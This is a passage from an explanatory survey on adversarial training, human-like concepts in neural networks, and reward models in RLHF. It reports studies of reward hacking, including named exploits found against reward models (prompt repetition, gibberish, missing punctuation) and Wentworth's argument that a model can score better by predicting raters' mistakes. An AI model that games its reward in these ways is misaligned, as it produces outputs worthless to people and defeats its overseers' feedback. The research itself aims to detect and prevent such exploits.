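Latent adversarial training made the difference between the two kinds of instruction more concentrated in the model's representations, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues had expected. The refusal direction from this model was also the most effective at disabling refusal in all three models. They conclude that the method made the model more vulnerable to an attack based on its own activations. But the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the model is more vulnerable than it would be under the original training. The advantage of adversarial training on embeddings is much clearer.

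A more concentrated representation of refusal is not necessarily a better concept of harm, because the harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections and probably also differed in topic and style. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly what the directions mean. In their plots of the two main directions of variation in several layers, harmful and harmless instructions overlapped more after latent adversarial training.

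The experiment therefore shows that training changed more than the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model's concepts moved closer to human ones. Researchers could test for that with harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and harmful requests written in polite, technical language. If training had improved the model's concept of harm, its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests should match people's judgements more closely on these cases, even when it was not deciding whether to refuse.

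### Training directly for human concepts

The company Guide Labs tried to give a language model human concepts directly, without adversarial training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first built a library of 33,732 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. A layer near the model's output then had to represent each passage as a sum:

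$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here k̂ comes from the labelled concepts, û comes from further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of two types across a thousandfold range of computation. With more computation, the models identified concepts more accurately, relied less on the remainder ε, and had less overlap between k̂ and û. Each labelled concept also made words more likely that better fitted its name. Larger models were easier to interpret on all four measures, with a modest loss in performance.

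"Disentangled" has a narrow meaning here because the measure of overlap tests only for linear dependence between the labelled concepts as a group and the unlabelled ones as a group. Concepts within either group could still interfere with one another, the kind of overlap that theories of superposition describe.

The trend was also less smooth within a single run. During the last third of Steerling-8B's main training, the overlap measure rose sharply to about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a training schedule that hid too much of the text while also giving the model fewer correct concept labels. After further training, the measure fell to 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 they had predicted from computation alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted from model size and the amount of data.

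Eight people were given lists of words associated with 34 concepts and rated the library's names for those concepts at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for misleading alternatives. This is good evidence that the names suit the words found in the training text. To check whether the names matched the model's own concept directions, Madsen and colleagues used another language model as the judge instead of people. Its ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5.

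Labels also did not guarantee control over the model's output. At the end of the main training, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its hidden states. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, and where steering worked, the text became less fluent.

Even so, the approach has a clear advantage over adversarial training for learning human concepts, because its labels supply people's vocabulary. Adversarial training on embeddings adds no information about which concepts people use beyond what is already in the text.

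### The missing experiment on a current large model

GPT-2 Small is small by current standards, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. An experiment comparing matched standard and robust versions of a current large language model with human judgements is still missing. Researchers could continue training three copies of an open model on the same text, one normally, one with adversarial perturbations and one with random perturbations of the same size. They would then choose versions that perform equally well on ordinary tasks, so that a loss of ability would not be mistaken for simplicity.

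People would need to take two kinds of test. In one, they would read passages that strongly activate a feature and predict which new passages will activate it, including some that activate it only moderately. In the other, they would judge the similarity of sentences and classify borderline cases, and researchers would measure how closely each model's representations match those answers, relative to the noise ceiling. If robust training only simplifies a model, the robust copy should have fewer active features but agree with people no more than the other copies. If it also makes concepts more human-like, agreement should rise on the borderline cases, including those that look nothing like the perturbations used in training.

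## What the findings imply for teaching machines human values

Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers train AI systems on human judgements instead. For language models, they usually show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. If R is the score that the reward model gives a response, then

$$P(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

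A response that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training against a learned score resembles an adversarial attack, since both search for inputs that raise a network's output. This suggests an argument for robust training:

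1. A system that pursues a learned score will produce whatever raises it.
2. The score depends on features that the reward model learned from a limited set of examples. Some of them may predict people's choices in those examples without being what people care about.
3. A strong enough search will find outputs that have these features but are worthless to people. This is reward hacking.
4. Robust training makes image classifiers rely less on patterns that people do not use, so it might do the same for reward models.

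Image classifiers illustrate the last two steps. Suppose someone wants a picture of a dog and searches for the image that a classifier scores highest as "dog". A standard network gives high scores to images that look like noise, so the search finds a high-scoring image that is useless to the person. With a robust network, the same search often produces a recognisable dog, but even robust networks give high scores to many images that look like noise.

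To apply these findings to human values, researchers need evidence that human-like representations make values easier to learn and that robust training makes reward models harder to exploit.

### Learning from few examples

People can give only so much feedback, so a system that learns their values has to generalise from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, used information theory to work out how a human-like representation could help. In their model, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a car?" If the learner's representation would give the opposite answer with probability ε, the number of answers it needs grows in proportion to

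$$\frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

A learner that disagrees with the teacher 10% of the time needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one that always agrees, and one that disagrees 30% of the time needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the learner learns nothing, but above 50% it does better again because it can reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between agreement and learning.

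Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 ImageNet networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgements and found that the networks that agreed most with people were best at learning new categories from a few images, but those that agreed least did better than those in the middle. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the five networks closest to people averaged 59.9%, the middle five 10.3% and the bottom five 30.9%.

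A model's agreement with people predicted about 20% of the variation in how well it learned from a single example per category. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used in the similarity judgements.

The training method shared by the BEiT models, rather than reversed answers, could explain much of the good performance at low agreement, because all of these models agreed very little with people and learned well from few examples. The study also compared networks that differed in size, design and training data. It supports the idea that human-like representations are useful, but it did not test whether adversarial training produces them.

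### Learning moral judgements

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested the link to values more directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and loyalty, with 20 people per scale. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another.

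The researchers then took similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. The program could not change the similarities. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of the human rating as its reward. It practised on 25 actions and was then limited to the other 25, with no further learning. It predicted the ratings of new actions by

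$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where y holds the ratings it has learned, K the similarities among the practised actions, and K_* the similarities between practised and new ones. Suppose the program has practised only on stealing, with a rating 40 points below neutral. If it treats refusing to pay a taxi driver as 0.8 similar to stealing, it predicts 32 points below neutral. If it treats the two as only 0.1 similar, it predicts 4 points below and may try the action.

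Programs with more human-like similarities chose better-rated new actions on nine of the ten scales, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual. As a control, they also based similarities on the length of each description. With human similarities, the program chose new actions with an average morality of 71 and took about 18 bad actions (rated below 50) in 1,000 steps. With length-based similarities, the average was 52 and the program took 438 bad actions.

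The human similarity ratings may already contain moral judgements, since people could call two actions similar because both are wrong. If so, the program received some of the moral judgements it was meant to learn. The benefit also shrank in more capable systems. When nine large language models chose actions directly from the text, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral actions, and the correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.1. The study also did not compare standard models with adversarially trained ones.

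### Adversarially trained reward models

There is better evidence that adversarial training makes reward models harder to exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack a reward model R₁ by writing responses that R₁ liked and a second reward model, R₂, did not. The attacker's own reward was

$$R_{adv} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

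T is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and C is a penalty large enough to make falling below T the worse outcome. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from R₂ counted heavily. An attack succeeded if R₁ preferred the attacker's response to an ordinary one and the judges disagreed with R₁. The table gives success rates according to human judges and, for comparison, includes responses from a model trained for too long against the same reward model.

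| Reward model | Trained attacker | Overlong training | A weakness the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Leaving out punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues then trained new reward models on the original human comparisons plus about 1,000 pairs in which the attacker's response was labeled worse. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. In a simulated test, their best performance was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the main gain was stability. The method took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

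*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model acting as judge preferred their responses. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary test comparisons than the standard one, yet produced a better language model. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead aims to protect the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training makes a response more or less likely.

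These results support the use of adversarial training, but they do not show that it works by making features more human-like. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker wrote whole new responses instead of making small changes, and the reward model learned from labelled examples of its own mistakes. It could have learned to penalise repeated prompts and missing punctuation without changing how it represents anything else. Researchers could check this by repeating Wynn and colleagues' similarity test on reward models before and after adversarial training.

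### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If capable systems learned human concepts anyway, teaching them values would be much easier. The independent alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a reason to expect this, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). It makes three claims:

- **The world allows short summaries.** Most details of an object make no difference far away. To predict what a gear does to the rest of a machine, it is enough to know its rotation angle, not the position of every atom.
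- **People's concepts are such summaries.** "Tree" and "car" keep the information that matters at a distance and drop the rest.
- **Many kinds of learner find the same ones.** Any system with limited computing power needs short summaries to make predictions.

John Wentworth argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), that children's learning supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. If each image has a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort images into apples and everything else. A learner with no preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images, but a baby needs one or two, so babies must start with strong expectations about which groupings are worth naming.

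Research on robustness gives this hypothesis mixed support, because networks converge, but not always on human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues found that different architectures learn the same patterns that humans can't perceive. Qian and colleagues found that robust networks separated categories in similar ways to one another, but were no closer to monkeys than standard networks were.

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that imperceptible patterns are not natural abstractions, because noise would wipe them out at a distance. Adversarial training would then make the remaining features look more human by removing those that do not matter under the hypothesis. This fits the recognisable images, but it does not explain the features that survive perturbation and still differ from people's, such as the blue sky that one robust classifier associated with horses.

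Values are a harder case than objects. Wentworth points out that people care about things like trees and windows, not quantum fields, so a system that shares these concepts has far fewer possible values to consider. But a commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that a concept like justice may depend on human instincts and evolutionary history, in which case a system could not learn it from the outside world as it learns about trees. Wentworth replied that what people care about affects which natural abstractions they use, but not which ones exist, which answers the objection only if justice is a natural abstraction. *Natural Abstractions*, a review that formalises several of his theorems, also criticises the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

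### How far a robust score can be trusted

Strong optimisation can take a system far from the examples used to test the score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports attacks that use meaningless text, and warns that good performance on familiar inputs guarantees little on unfamiliar ones. As with image classifiers, robustness on some inputs does not establish how a reward model will behave on others.

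RLHF already has a partial answer to this, since it usually limits how far the language model can move:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The last term grows as the model π's response probabilities move away from those of the original model π₀. A large β keeps the search where the reward model is more reliable, but it also limits how much the language model can improve. Developers can also repeatedly attack and retrain the reward model, as Bukharin and colleagues did. But their method depends on a second reward model to recognise bad responses, so it can miss mistakes that both models make.

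A score that withstood every attack could still measure the wrong thing. Robust vision research measures whether networks and people see the same object, but two people can agree about what a photograph shows and disagree about whether what it shows is morally wrong. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of English-speaking internet users in the United States, and note that moral judgements vary between cultures and individuals. Shared concepts may still be necessary for teaching values, because a system that does not know what people count as an injury will struggle to learn not to injure them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compare the problem to a modern chemist teaching a sixteenth-century alchemist, who would misread the demonstrations because he categorizes the world differently.

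A system can also have a human concept and not act on it. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth notes that a perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody could use them as a goal without knowing where in the simulation to find them. He gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world will represent human values in some simple form, but only a 10% to 20% chance that training on human feedback would then make a system pursue them, or about 10% overall. Feedback records what people approved rather than what is good, so a system that models the raters accurately can score better by predicting their mistakes than by pursuing their values.

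Recent experiments suggest that reward models contain information that their scores don't reflect. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "hacker" model to search for weaknesses in a reward model, and an "auditor" to recognise exploitative responses from the reward model's internal activations. It then uses the auditor to reduce the reward for those responses. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a known weakness, and finds severe failures in eight reward models. Its remedy identifies the directions in the activations that are associated with exploits and removes them from the weights that produce the final score, leaving the representation unchanged.

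These repairs are encouraging because they make better use of existing concepts rather than requiring new ones. But *HARVE* relies on examples of exploits that someone has already recognised, and neither method is designed to correct mistakes in human judgements. If all the raters approve of a harmful response, it enters the training data as a good example, and adversarial training will make the reward model apply that judgement more robustly too.
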